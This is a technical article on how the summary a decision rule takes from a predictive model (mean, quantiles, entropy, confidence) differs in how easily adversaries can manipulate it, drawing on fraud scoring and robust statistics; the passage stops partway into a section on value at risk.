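# Which outputs of a predictive model a decision rule can trust under attack

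## Predictive distributions, automated gates and the ways to attack them

Banks, online shops, lenders and email providers leave many routine decisions to statistical models. A model computes a number for each case, and a fixed rule turns the number into an action. Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, gives each payment a risk score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*. Stripe blocks high-risk payments and lets elevated-risk payments through, though shops on some plans can queue elevated-risk payments for staff review. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a newer arrangement in which separate models estimate separate kinds of fraud, but each model still has its own blocking threshold.

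A *gate* is a decision rule that compares a number with a threshold and then accepts the case, blocks it, abstains or passes it on. The number is a *summary*, chosen by the gate's designer, of the model's *predictive distribution*, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible outcomes for one input. People who benefit from a wrong decision will try to change that number, and some summaries may be easier to change than others. Which summary a gate should use depends on how the adversary gets at the system and which mistakes would harm the gate's owner most.

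### Eight numbers from one prediction

In an invented example, a shop receives a $500 payment for a pair of shoes. The model predicts that the shop will lose nothing with probability 90%, $100 with probability 4% (a partial refund after a dispute), and the full $500 with probability 6%. A fraudster then disguises the payment well enough to shift two percentage points of probability from the $500 loss to no loss.

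| Number the gate could use | Before the disguise | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | $34 | $24 |
| Most probable loss (mode) | $0 | $0 |
| Median loss | $0 | $0 |
| 95% quantile | $500 | $100 |
| Variance (squared dollars) | 14,244 | 9,824 |
| Entropy | 0.57 bits | 0.48 bits |
| Top probability | 90% | 92% |
| Stated confidence | whatever the model writes | whatever the model writes |

The outcome has a 95% probability of being at or below the 95% quantile; the median is the 50% quantile. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, is zero when one outcome is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The top probability, often called "confidence", is the probability of the mode. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) distinguishes entropy, which depends on the shape of the whole distribution, from the top probability, which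 depends only on the mode. If the model spread the remaining 10% over twenty possible losses, the entropy would rise but the top probability would stay at 90%.

Unlike the other outputs, stated confidence is text that a language model writes when a user asks how sure it is, and the stated figure need not match the model's internal probabilities. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that this figure is generally too high.

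If nobody is tampering, a gate designer can choose among these numbers by starting from the loss that a decision-maker suffers for a wrong prediction, as Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) do in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. If the loss is the squared error, the best single prediction is the mean, and the expected remaining loss is the variance. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the best report is the whole distribution, and the expected remaining loss is its entropy. The same method gives the median for absolute error, and the mode when every wrong answer has the same loss, with one minus the top probability as the remaining loss. Two designers with different loss functions can therefore rightly use different summaries. But this method takes the distribution as given, and an adversary can change it.

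Costs can fix the threshold too. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a fraud system in use at Amazon that either passes an order or sends it to human investigators. Let *v* be the price and *s* the probability of fraud. Passing the order earns the profit margin *m* on an honest sale and loses a share *d* of the price on a fraudulent one. An investigation costs *c*, plus *f* for the annoyance if the customer was honest. Comparing the expected profits gives the rule: pass the order if

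$$s < 1 - \frac{vd - c}{v(m+d) + f}.$$

With a margin of 10%, a loss share of 90% and invented costs of $5 for the investigation and $20 for the annoyance, a $500 order passes if its fraud probability is below 14%, and a $50 order passes if it is below 43%. This makes economic sense, but it also lets the buyer influence the threshold by choosing the price.

### Uncertainty about the outcome and about the model

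Gates that abstain or call in a human usually rely on an uncertainty measure such as variance, entropy or disagreement among several models. Researchers distinguish two sources of this uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is about the outcome, since two payments can have identical records and only one of them be fraud. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about which model is correct, and it arises when there is too little data of the right kind to choose between several that fit equally well. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but, by the usual definition, not aleatoric uncertainty.

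The most common formula splits the entropy of the averaged prediction in two:

$$H[Y \mid x, \mathcal{D}] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[Y; \theta \mid x, \mathcal{D}].$$

Here *x* is the input, *Y* the outcome, 𝒟 the training data and θ the settings of one model. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models and represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures how much the models disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty.

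Suppose two models estimate the chance that the shoe order is fraudulent. If both estimate 50%, the average is 50% and the entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one estimates 0% and the other 100%, the average and entropy are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic. A gate on the averaged distribution treats both cases alike, but an adversary who disables one model changes the average only in the second case, to 0% or 100%.

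In practice the split is much less clean. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five image classifiers on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in pictures of house numbers, which fit none of the classes. The epistemic term was not systematically higher for the house numbers than for the ordinary photographs, as it should have been if it measured ignorance, and it mostly rose and fell with the aleatoric term. Disagreement among *M* models can also add at most log *M* to the entropy, about 2.3 bits for five models, however strange the input, and it adds nothing when all the models make the same confident mistake. Bickford Smith and colleagues also object that, with limited data, the formula's two terms can be very poor estimates of what more data would and would not resolve. A gate that abstains when "epistemic uncertainty" is high may therefore fail to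 abstain on the unfamiliar inputs its owner wanted it to catch.

### Four places where an adversary can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by whether they happen while the model trains or after its deployment. A finer division helps for gates because the *attack budget*, the limit on what the adversary may do, is measured in different units depending on where the attack occurs.

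An attacker can corrupt the **training or calibration data**. Calibration data are the held-out cases that the owner uses to set thresholds or adjust probabilities. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes a spammer who first sends harmless messages containing the words of a coming advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts words retrains on these messages, learns to treat the words as harmless, and lets the real advertisement through. Stripe's models learn from shops' reports of fraud, so false reports could corrupt their training data. The attacker's budget is the number or share of records they can corrupt.

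An attacker can change **the input at the time of use**, as a spammer does by misspelling a telltale word. For card fraud, *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the data about a transaction into what the thief controls (such as the amount), what the thief knows but cannot change (the card number) and what the thief does not know (the card's history). Research on images usually limits the size of the attacker's change, since a human might notice a large one. Lunghi and colleagues argue that this limit makes little sense for payments, where investigators look only at the few most suspicious transactions. The thief is limited instead by the supply of stolen cards, any of which the bank may block after a failed attempt.

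**An attacker may control some of the votes or samples that the system combines.** A familiar example is bought reviews that change a product's average star rating. FraudFox combines risk scores from several modules, and an adversary might control one of the modules. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model by sending updates to a server that merges them, and a few clients can send false updates. The attacker's budget is the number of votes they control, and how much those votes can change the result depends on the rule for combining them. On Stripe's dashboard, the overall risk level is the maximum of up to three scores, so an attacker can raise it by inflating one score but can lower it only by lowering every high score.

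**The behaviour that the model scores.** Attackers can change their behaviour to get a better score, and unlike in an input attack, the data stay true. A fraudster who splits a $500 purchase into ten of $50 changes the purchase itself, whereas one who hides a computer's location falsifies the description of the purchase. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to "flock" just below the line between passing and investigation, and FraudFox gives orders near that line extra weight when it updates. This is a sensible response, but it may make another attack easier, because anyone who can get false labels onto orders near the line has more influence on the next update. The attacker's budget is the number of attempts, or more generally the amount of optimisation against the score.

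### Two directions of attack

An adversary can make bad cases look safe, which Barreno and colleagues called an integrity attack, or make good cases look doubtful, which they called an availability attack. For example, a virus writer seeks false negatives so that a file passes the scanner, while a merchant might seek false positives so that a security system blocks a competitor's customers.

Gates that use confidence or uncertainty are open to what *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls overconfidence and underconfidence attacks, neither of which has to change the predicted label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves only the applicants for whom its model makes its most confident predictions. If an adversary raises the model's confidence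 in applicants who will default, the lender loses money even though the model's overall accuracy never drops. Human review is only a partial remedy, because a manipulated score can mislead the reviewer as well as the gate. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) cites studies in which people relied more on a model when it reported high confidence.

Attacks in the other direction target the people and systems that handle the cases a gate rejects. In an example from Ledda and colleagues, an attacker raises the uncertainty on tumour scans so that doctors spend their time rechecking sound results. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, attacked systems that act on a prediction only if a program can prove that no small change to the input would alter it. By poisoning 1% of the training data, they cut the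 share of provable predictions by up to 95 percentage points for inputs carrying a hidden trigger. The remaining proofs were still valid, but all other cases went to the fallback. The model's owner can also be the adversary. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on models that abstain, considers an institution that deliberately lowers its model's confidence for chosen groups of cases so that it can refuse them service while appearing cautious.

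Attackers can also get bad cases through by flooding the reviewers. *PixSim* (2026), which simulates fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system with a limited number of analysts, shows the mechanism without an attacker by adding noise until the fraud scores pile up at their maximum. One rule, designed to respect the analysts' capacity, then raised alerts regardless of the queue. About 99% of the alerts expired before anyone looked at them, and the analysts caught at most 0.5% of the victims' money in time. Another rule, which blocked the top scores outright, made 423,000 false blocks at the highest noise level. *READY or Not* (2026), on business software agents, makes the more general point that the share of cases a gate defers doesn't show what happens to them afterwards. A fair test of a gate therefore has to include what happens to deferred cases in the queue.

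Raising a model's confidence can be easier than lowering it. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) changed the links in networks to attack graph neural networks, models that classify a network's members, such as linked accounts. The attacks worked well at raising confidence to nearly 100% but often failed to lower it, partly because they had to preserve the predicted label and a small change could move a close case into another class. An adversary who does not need to preserve the label would not face this particular difficulty.

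### Measuring manipulability

*Manipulability* is the change in a gate's decisions per unit of attack budget. For a gate on summary *T* and a budget *b*,

$$M_T(b) = \frac{\text{share of cases whose decision the adversary can flip with budget } b}{b}.$$

The share should cover one direction at a time, either bad cases that now pass or good cases that the gate now stops or defers. It should be reported with the budget, since a gate may withstand corruption up to some level and then fail abruptly. Robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly corrupted data, has two older measures, the influence function and the breakdown point, but these describe how far the summary moves, while manipulability also takes the threshold into account.

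Summaries should be compared at equal clean performance, which means equal error rates on cases that nobody has tampered with. Otherwise, a gate that blocks every payment would look ideal because its manipulability is zero, even though it is useless. The median in the shoe example is nearly as bad. Hardly any disguise changes it, but it is $0 whenever the chance of a loss is below 50%, so a gate based on it would approve almost all fraud. *GLiDE* (2026), which covers a model for fast automated decisions, gives the two usual measures for a gate that acts on confident predictions and defers the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the gate handles itself, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. A tester with only one threshold to adjust can usually match just one of these measures exactly and should report the gap in the other.

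The raw change in an output is a poor guide to an attack's effect on a gate, because the units are arbitrary. Galil and El-Yaniv note that a confidence score need not be a probability, and that what matters is how it ranks cases. The fraudster's disguise lowered the variance of the predicted loss by 4,420 but the standard deviation by only 20, from 119 to 99. Yet a gate that blocks above a variance of 10,000 blocks the same cases as one that blocks above a standard deviation of 100.

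The same problem is harder to see when gates use different summaries. Suppose the shop has tuned two gates to equal error rates on untouched payments. One blocks a payment when the mean loss exceeds $30, and the other when the 95% quantile exceeds $50. The disguise cut the mean from $34 to $24, so the first gate now lets the payment through. The second gate still blocks it, because the disguise cut the quantile from $500 to $100, which is still above the threshold.

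## Theory: how corrupted values move means, quantiles and measures of spread

With other thresholds, the disguised shoe payment would have passed the gate on the 95% quantile but failed the gate on the mean. Robust statistics offers a more general comparison. It assumes that an adversary controls only some of the values used to compute a summary. The values could be the votes of several models, repeated samples from one model, or the past scores from which a gate's owner calculates a threshold. The adversary may want to raise or lower the summary, and for many summaries one direction is much easier than the other.

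The influence function describes the effect of a few bad values on a summary, and the breakdown point is the share of bad values that makes the summary useless. Both ideas go back to the statistician Frank Hampel. His 1974 paper, *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, describes the influence function as essentially the derivative of an estimator. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the breakdown point to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and its simpler finite-sample version to David Donoho and Peter Huber in the early 1980s.

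### The effect of a few bad values

Suppose an adversary replaces a small share ε of the honest distribution *F* with copies of a single value *z*. The result is the mixture *F*<sub>ε</sub> = (1 − ε)*F* + εδ<sub>*z*</sub>, where δ<sub>*z*</sub> puts all its probability on *z*. Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for M-Posteriors*, give the standard definition of the influence function of a summary *T*:

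$$\mathrm{IF}(z; T, F) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0^+} \frac{T(F_\varepsilon) - T(F)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the influence at *z* is 3, then 1% of contamination at *z* moves the summary by about 0.03.

The mixture has mean (1 − ε)μ + ε*z*, so the contamination moves the mean by ε(*z* − μ). The influence function is therefore *z* − μ, which has no upper limit because the adversary can make *z* as large as they like.

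For the *p*-quantile *q*, let *f* be the density of the honest values, which is high where values are crowded together and low where they are sparse. The new quantile *q*<sub>ε</sub> must still have a share *p* of the mixture at or below it:

$$(1-\varepsilon)F(q_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{1}\{z \le q_\varepsilon\} = p.$$

The term **1**{·} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Differentiating at ε = 0 and solving for the change in the quantile gives

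$$\mathrm{IF}(z) = \frac{p - \mathbf{1}\{z \le q\}}{f(q)}.$$

Prendergast and Staudte (2015), in *When large n is not enough*, use the same formula to study ratios of income quantiles. The influence takes only two values, *p*/*f*(*q*) for *z* above the quantile and −(1 − *p*)/*f*(*q*) for *z* below it. A bad value just above the quantile therefore moves it exactly as far as one a million times larger. But the density *f*(*q*) is in the denominator, so a quantile in a sparse part of the distribution can still move a long way.

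The variance of the mixture is (1 − ε)σ² + ε(1 − ε)(*z* − μ)², and its derivative at ε = 0 is (*z* − μ)² − σ². The derivative grows with the square of the distance from the mean, so distant values affect the variance even more than the mean. Values less than one standard deviation from the mean lower the variance, but the derivative is never below −σ².

For entropy, let the outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. Contamination on outcome *k* multiplies every probability by 1 − ε and then adds ε to *p*<sub>*k*</sub>. At ε = 0, the derivative of −Σ *p*<sub>*j*</sub> log *p*<sub>*j*</sub> with respect to ε is −log *p*<sub>*k*</sub> − *H*, where *H* is the original entropy. *Influence Functions for Machine Learning* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2014) uses this kind of derivative to correct rough estimates of entropy. The influence grows without limit as *p*<sub>*k*</sub>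 approaches zero. In the shoe example, it is about +4.1 bits at the rare $100 loss and −0.4 bits at $0, so an adversary who can only add samples can raise the entropy about ten times as fast as they can lower it. The top probability is much less sensitive. Its influence is 1 − *p*<sub>max</sub> at the most probable outcome and −*p*<sub>max</sub> at every other outcome, so its size never exceeds 1.

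Huber's estimator is a compromise between the mean and the median. The mean is the number *T* at which the differences *x*<sub>*i*</sub> − *T* add up to zero. Huber's estimator clips each difference to the range from −*c* to *c* before adding, so a distant value counts no more than one at distance *c*. The clipping function is a score function, and the influence function is proportional to it, so limiting the score also limits the influence.

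### One outlier among 1,000 values

Suppose a payment company collects 1,000 values a day, which follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ when nobody tampers with them. An adversary adds one value at 10σ, so the corrupted share ε is about 0.001. The table shows the influence functions multiplied by ε. Its third column gives the ordinary sampling error, which is how much the summary typically moves from day to day without tampering. The last column is for a monitor that raises an alarm when the day's summary exceeds a threshold, set separately for each summary so that 5% of days without tampering cause an alarm.

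| Summary | Shift caused by the outlier | Ordinary sampling error | False alarm rate with the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.010σ | 0.032σ | 9.2% |
| Huber's clipped mean (*c* = 1.345σ) | 0.0016σ | 0.032σ | 5.5% |
| Median | 0.00125σ | 0.040σ | 5.3% |
| 95% quantile | 0.009σ | 0.067σ | 6.6% |
| 99% quantile | 0.037σ | 0.118σ | 9.2% |
| Variance | 9.9% | 4.5% | 72% |
| Interquartile range | 0.12% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
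| Median absolute deviation | 0.12% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the values from their median.

The 99% quantile moves nearly four times as far as the mean here, even though quantiles are generally considered robust. Only about ten of the 1,000 values lie above it, and neighbouring values there are far apart, so a shift of one place moves the quantile a long way. The 99% quantile also varies more from day to day, so its monitor needs a wider margin. Once each threshold allows for this variation, the outlier harms the mean and quantile monitors equally. It affects the variance monitor far more, because one bad value in a thousand sets off that monitor's alarm on most days.

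These rankings depend on how far away the outlier is. At 100σ the mean would move by 0.10σ, while the quantiles would not move any further. The mean moves more than the median once the outlier is beyond about 1.25σ, more than the 95% quantile beyond about 9σ, and more than the 99% quantile beyond about 37σ. If the system rejects any value beyond 10σ as impossible, the mean is less exposed than its unbounded influence function suggests, and a high quantile may be the worse choice.

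An outlier's effect on a quantile also depends on its direction. An outlier at −10σ lowers the mean by 0.010σ, as much as one at +10σ raises it. But it lowers the 95% quantile by only 0.0005σ, about one nineteenth as far as the +10σ outlier raises it. This asymmetry protects only against attackers who add values. An attacker who can replace a value above the 95% quantile with one below it lowers the quantile by 0.0097σ, exactly as far as the opposite swap raises it. Attackers who post fake reviews add values, while attackers who have taken over accounts may be able to overwrite existing ones.

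Many models calculate a "95% quantile" by fitting a normal curve to the values and taking the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations. Anything that shifts the mean or the standard deviation can therefore shift this number. The outlier at 10σ moves it by about 0.09σ, ten times as far as it moves the quantile obtained by sorting the values. The fitted 99% quantile moves by about 0.125σ. So a gate's designer has to know how the system computes a summary as well as what it is called.

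### The breakdown point and its two directions

An influence function describes the effect of small amounts of contamination, and the finite-sample breakdown point describes the effect of large amounts. The breakdown point is the smallest share *m*/*n* of the values that an adversary must replace to push the summary arbitrarily far. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (Avanzi, Lavender and colleagues, 2022), a paper on estimating insurers' future claims, gives the two classic cases. One bad value is enough to ruin the mean, but ruining the median takes half of the data. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/*n*, which statisticians round to 0 because it approaches 0 as the sample grows.

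The breakdown point of the *p*-quantile can be found by counting. Of 1,000 values, about 50 lie above the 95% quantile. If an adversary replaces slightly more than 50 values with enormous ones, the quantile becomes one of them. Pushing the quantile down without limit requires replacing about 950. In general, pushing the *p*-quantile up requires replacing a share 1 − *p* of the values, and pushing it down requires replacing a share *p*. Prendergast and Staudte give the same argument and conclude that the breakdown point is the smaller of the two, min(*p*, 1 − *p*).

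| Summary | Share needed to push it up without limit | Share needed to push it down without limit, or to zero for measures of spread | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | one value | one value | 0 |
| Median | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *p*-quantile | 1 − *p* | *p* | min(*p*, 1 − *p*) |
| 95% quantile | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| Maximum | one value | all values | 0 |
| Variance | one value | all but one | 0 |
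| Interquartile range | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Median absolute deviation | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An adversary who corrupts a quarter of the data can move one quartile without limit, and the interquartile range with it. Shrinking the range to zero takes half of the data, because all the values between the two quartiles must be made equal. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst share of cases, can be made arbitrarily large by a single huge loss because it is an average. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, proves that a whole class of symmetric estimators with a bounded, non-decreasing score function, including the clipped mean, has the same breakdown point as the median, 1/2. According to the table of outliers, the clipped mean is also almost as precise as the ordinary mean on uncorrupted normal data.

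An attacker who controls a single value can raise the maximum without limit, but no attacker can lower it below the largest value that remains honest. A gate that flags cases with a high maximum suspicion score is a good choice if its owner mainly worries about missed fraud, and a bad one if competitors want it to block honest customers. High quantiles have the same asymmetry to a lesser degree. An attacker must control a share of about *p* of the values to lower the *p*-quantile without limit, and about 1 − *p* to raise it without limit. Moving to a higher quantile therefore makes bad cases harder to hide and false alarms easier to cause by the same amount. The median maximizes the smaller of the two shares, and is the natural choice only if both errors are about equally bad.

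The dangerous direction reverses when the quantile sets the gate's threshold. Suppose the owner blocks any payment with a score above the 99% quantile of past honest payments. An adversary who adds high-scoring records to that history raises the threshold, which lets fraud pass. Raising the 99% quantile takes just over 1% of the records, far fewer than lowering it, so the asymmetry that would otherwise protect the gate against missed fraud makes it easier to attack.

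### Damage before breakdown

Breakdown points describe the worst possible damage to a statistic, but a gate can fail after a modest shift. Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, therefore study how many values an adversary must change to move a statistic by a fixed amount, and how far the statistic can move if the adversary changes *m* values.

An adversary who replaces 40 of the 1,000 normal values above can move the median by 0.10σ in either direction. They can raise the 95% quantile by 0.68σ, to the old 99% quantile, by overwriting low values with high ones, but can lower it by only 0.30σ. They can raise the 99% quantile without limit, so it has already broken down in that direction, but can lower it by at most 0.68σ. The asymmetry therefore appears well before breakdown and, unlike the classical breakdown point, depends on the data. In Ke and Avella Medina's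 simulations, the same number of bad values moved a clipped estimate of the centre further when the honest data contained more extreme values.

An adversary who replaces 5% of a large set of normally distributed values can raise the standard deviation without limit, but can lower it by only about 15%, by moving the most extreme values to the centre. The same adversary can raise the median absolute deviation by about 13% and lower it by about 11%. Replacing the standard deviation with a robust measure such as the median absolute deviation therefore helps a lot against an adversary who wants to make the system look uncertain, but very little against one who wants to make it look sure. If a gate sends cases to a human whenever the spread is high, the second adversary is usually the one who gets bad cases through, by keeping the spread low.

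Outliers can also escape detection by inflating the measured spread, which Avanzi and colleagues call masking. Suppose a system discards any value more than three standard deviations from the mean, and an adversary places a share ε of the values at one distant point. These values pull the mean towards themselves and inflate the standard deviation, so they are always less than √((1 − ε)/ε) standard deviations from the mean, however far away the adversary places them. At ε = 10% this limit is exactly 3, so the rule never discards any of them. Measuring distance from the median, in units of the median absolute deviation, avoids the problem as long as the bad values make up well under half the data.

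Sometimes the owner needs a mean, for example to budget for total losses, and can't substitute an order statistic such as the median. Passeggeri and Reid (2023), in *A universal robustification procedure*, divide the data into blocks, calculate the estimate in each block, and take a quantile of the results, such as the median. With 1,050 values in 21 blocks of 50, an adversary must spoil 11 block means to control their median, which takes only 11 bad values if each lands in a different block. That is about 1% of the data, far below the 50% needed for the plain median but 11 times as many values as it takes to ruin the plain mean. Passeggeri and Reid prove that the result keeps its usual normal sampling distribution if the number of bad values grows more slowly than the fourth root of the sample size and the uncorrupted data aren't too heavy-tailed. This covers a handful of bad values among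 thousands, but not an adversary who controls a fixed percentage of the data.

### Scores with a limited range

Most gates use probabilities or scores between 0 and 1. Replacing *m* of *n* such scores moves their mean by at most *m*/*n*, so an adversary cannot push it towards infinity, and the classical breakdown point is little help. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Breakdown Points* gives a more general definition, in which a summary breaks down once the adversary can push it to the edge of its possible range. Under this definition the mean is harder to break down than the median, which reverses the usual ranking. With 21 honest scores strictly between 0 and 1, the adversary needs to replace 11 of them to bring the median to 0, but all 21 to bring the mean to 0.

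The owner of a gate needs to know how many scores an adversary must corrupt to move the summary across the threshold, rather than to the edge of its range, and that number depends on the other scores. Suppose 21 models each give a case a suspicion score, and the gate flags the case if a summary of the scores reaches a threshold. In the first example, all the scores are 0.9, the threshold is 0.8, and an adversary hides the case by setting some scores to 0. Two zeros lower the mean to 0.814 and three lower it to 0.771, so a gate on the mean misses the case once the adversary controls three scores. A gate on the median still flags it until the adversary controls 11.

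In the second example, 11 scores are 0.9, the other 10 are 0.1, and the threshold is 0.3. The mean is 0.519, and the adversary has to set six of the high scores to 0 to bring it below 0.3. But the median falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when just one high score is set to 0, because the high scores had a majority of only one.

The table also includes the upper quartile (here the sixth-highest score) and the maximum. It adds an attack in the other direction, in which all 21 scores start at 0.1 and the adversary raises some to 1 to cause a false alarm.

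| Summary the gate uses | Scores needed to hide the case: all at 0.9, threshold 0.8 | Scores needed to hide the case: 11 at 0.9 and 10 at 0.1, threshold 0.3 | Scores needed for a false alarm: all at 0.1, threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| Median | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Upper quartile | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Maximum | 21 | 11 | 1 |

A gate on a quantile counts how many scores are at or above the threshold. If *h* scores are high, hiding the case from the median takes *h* − 10 changes, whatever the exact scores are. A gate on the mean adds up the scores' distances from the threshold. If the high scores all equal *s*, the mean is *x̄* and the threshold is *t*, hiding the case takes the smallest whole number of changes above *n*(*x̄* − *t*)/*s*. When the threshold is close to the scores of bad cases, hiding a case takes few changes and causing a false alarm takes many. Lowering the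 threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 cuts the number of changes needed for a false alarm against the mean from 17 to five.

The median is better if the models nearly always agree about bad cases, and the mean can be better if they often disagree. The examples use the same threshold for every summary to keep the arithmetic simple, and the numbers would change if the thresholds were set so that every summary performed equally well on clean data. A designer would then need to know how scores are distributed on real bad cases, because neither the influence function nor the breakdown point contains this information.

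### The decision breakdown point

The *decision breakdown point* is the smallest share of values that an adversary must replace to change the gate's decision:

$$\frac{1}{n}\min\{m : \text{replacing some } m \text{ of the } n \text{ values changes the decision}\}.$$

In the first example, the decision breakdown point is 3/21, or 14%, for the mean and 11/21, or 52%, for the median. In the second, it is 29% for the mean and 5% for the median. Unlike the classical breakdown point, it depends on the threshold and the particular case. It is closely related to manipulability, because the share of cases with a decision breakdown point at or below a given budget is the share the adversary can flip with that budget.

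The idea comes from the theory of statistical tests. A test is also a gate, because it compares a statistic with a threshold and either rejects a hypothesis or does not. Ke and Avella Medina take the definition from Zhang (1996) and split it into two numbers, one for overturning a rejection and one for forcing a rejection. An older approach, which considers whole populations instead of one sample, has two measures, described in *Robust Hypothesis Testing via Lq-Likelihood* (Qin and Priebe, 2016). The level breakdown point is roughly the amount of contamination needed to drive a test's p-value to 0, which guarantees a false alarm. The power breakdown point is roughly the amount needed to drive the p-value to 1, which hides a real effect.

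Qin and Priebe also show that outliers can change a test's result on real data. In 506 housing records from Boston, the mean property-tax rate is 408.2, but it falls to 311.9 without a cluster of very high values. The standard test rejects 311.9 as the true centre. Qin and Priebe's test gives low weight to values that are improbable under the assumed model, and does not reject centres near 300. The outliers had this effect without any tampering, and whether to treat the cluster as an error or as a real group of expensive districts depends on what the user wants to know.

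If the threshold also depends on the data, a bad value can have the opposite effect from what its size suggests. The *t*-test divides the mean by its estimated standard error and detects an effect if the result is above about 2. Suppose 100 values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a *t* of 5. If an adversary adds a single value of 1,000, the mean rises from 0.5 to 10.4, but the standard error rises from 0.1 to 9.9, so *t* falls to 1.05 and the test no longer detects the effect. Ke and Avella Medina's bounds allow for contamination of both the estimate and the standard error, unlike Zhang's earlier results.

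In Ke and Avella Medina's simulations of robust tests, the share of the data that had to be corrupted to overturn a rejection was smallest when the true effect was close to zero, and rose steadily as the effect became stronger. An average over all cases therefore understates how easily those near the threshold can be overturned. Fraudsters who keep their orders just below a gate's threshold, as FraudFox's designers expect, would be operating in this region. Larger samples raised the share only slightly, and Ke and Avella Medina prove that, under suitable conditions, the decision breakdown point settles at a fixed percentage as the sample grows. Adding votes therefore increases the number an attacker must corrupt, but doesn't help against one who can corrupt a constant share of them.

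Distorting a test's results can take much less contamination than forcing its decision. *Three-group variance-ratio tests for heteroscedasticity in linear regression* (2026) studies tests of whether a regression's errors are more spread out in one part of the data than in another. A single observation can force several of the usual tests to report a difference. The paper's outlier-resistant version compares robust measures of spread in three parts of the data. At its default setting, an adversary needs to corrupt about 8% of all observations, concentrated in one part, to force a false alarm. Randomly placed outliers making up 10% of the data did not break the test, and raised its false alarm rate only to between 7% and 11%. But concentrated outliers distorted the results well below the 8% bound, so it is too optimistic to treat a breakdown point as a safe level of contamination.

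The same measure can compare a model's best guess with its stated uncertainty. Suppose a system estimates the loss distribution for the shoe order from 1,000 samples, of which 900 show no loss, 40 show a loss of $100 and 60 show a loss of $500. To change the most probable outcome, the adversary must convert at least 421 of the zero-loss samples into $500 losses. Now suppose a gate abstains when the entropy is above 0.5 bits. The entropy starts at 0.57 bits, and converting 14 of the $100 samples into zero-loss samples brings it just below 0.5, so the gate no longer abstains. This takes about one-thirtieth as many conversions as changing the prediction. Converting all 100 samples that show a loss into zero-loss samples removes all sign of uncertainty.

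### Corrupted data and altered inputs

These results all apply to values that a system summarizes directly. If the adversary instead corrupts the data a model learns from, the choice of summary for the model's prediction may make no difference. Suppose a model predicts the next value with a normal curve centred on the average of its training data. The curve's mean and median both equal that average, so one bad training record can move both as far as the adversary likes.

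Marusic and colleagues prove a more general result for Bayesian models, which express uncertainty as a probability distribution over their parameters. For the class they study, the means and quantiles of this distribution have the same breakdown point as the distribution itself, so protection has to come from how the model learns. With a convex loss function, a bounded score function and a prior that carries little information, the breakdown point is 1/2. If the score function is unbounded, a single record can have unlimited influence. Quantile regression can also lack the robustness of a simple quantile, and Passeggeri and Reid note that one bad observation can destroy it. Researchers have extended influence functions to trained networks to estimate how one training record affects a prediction, but the simple formulas for means and quantiles do not apply there.

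The theory fits altered inputs even less well. Contamination leaves a share 1 − ε of the values uncorrupted, and every guarantee above depends on that share. When a fraudster changes the description of a payment, the model computes a new predictive distribution, with no guarantee that most of the old one survives. The disguise in the shoe example happened to move two percentage points of probability, which looks like 2% contamination, but a slightly different disguise might have moved 50. An altered input can also corrupt the outputs of many models at once if they share a weakness, even though the adversary controls none of their votes.

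In the simplest such attack, the altered input lowers every possible loss in the prediction by the same amount. The mean, the median and every other quantile then fall by that amount, while the variance and the interquartile range do not change. The median's breakdown point of 1/2 therefore gives it no advantage over the mean, and a gate based on the spread would not detect the attack.

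## Theory: what happens when the party being scored optimises against the score

People who control their own outcomes can change them until the score is acceptable, even if the predictive distribution is perfectly accurate. The most developed theory of this comes from finance. A bank's risk manager computes one number from the distribution of a portfolio's possible losses and sets a limit on it. The trader, who knows which number is computed and what the limit is, then chooses the portfolio. The attack budget is the trader's freedom to rearrange gains and losses, and the error to avoid is approving a dangerous portfolio.

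### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk is a high quantile of the loss, and expected shortfall is the average loss in the cases beyond that quantile. For a loss *Y* and a level *p* such as 99%,

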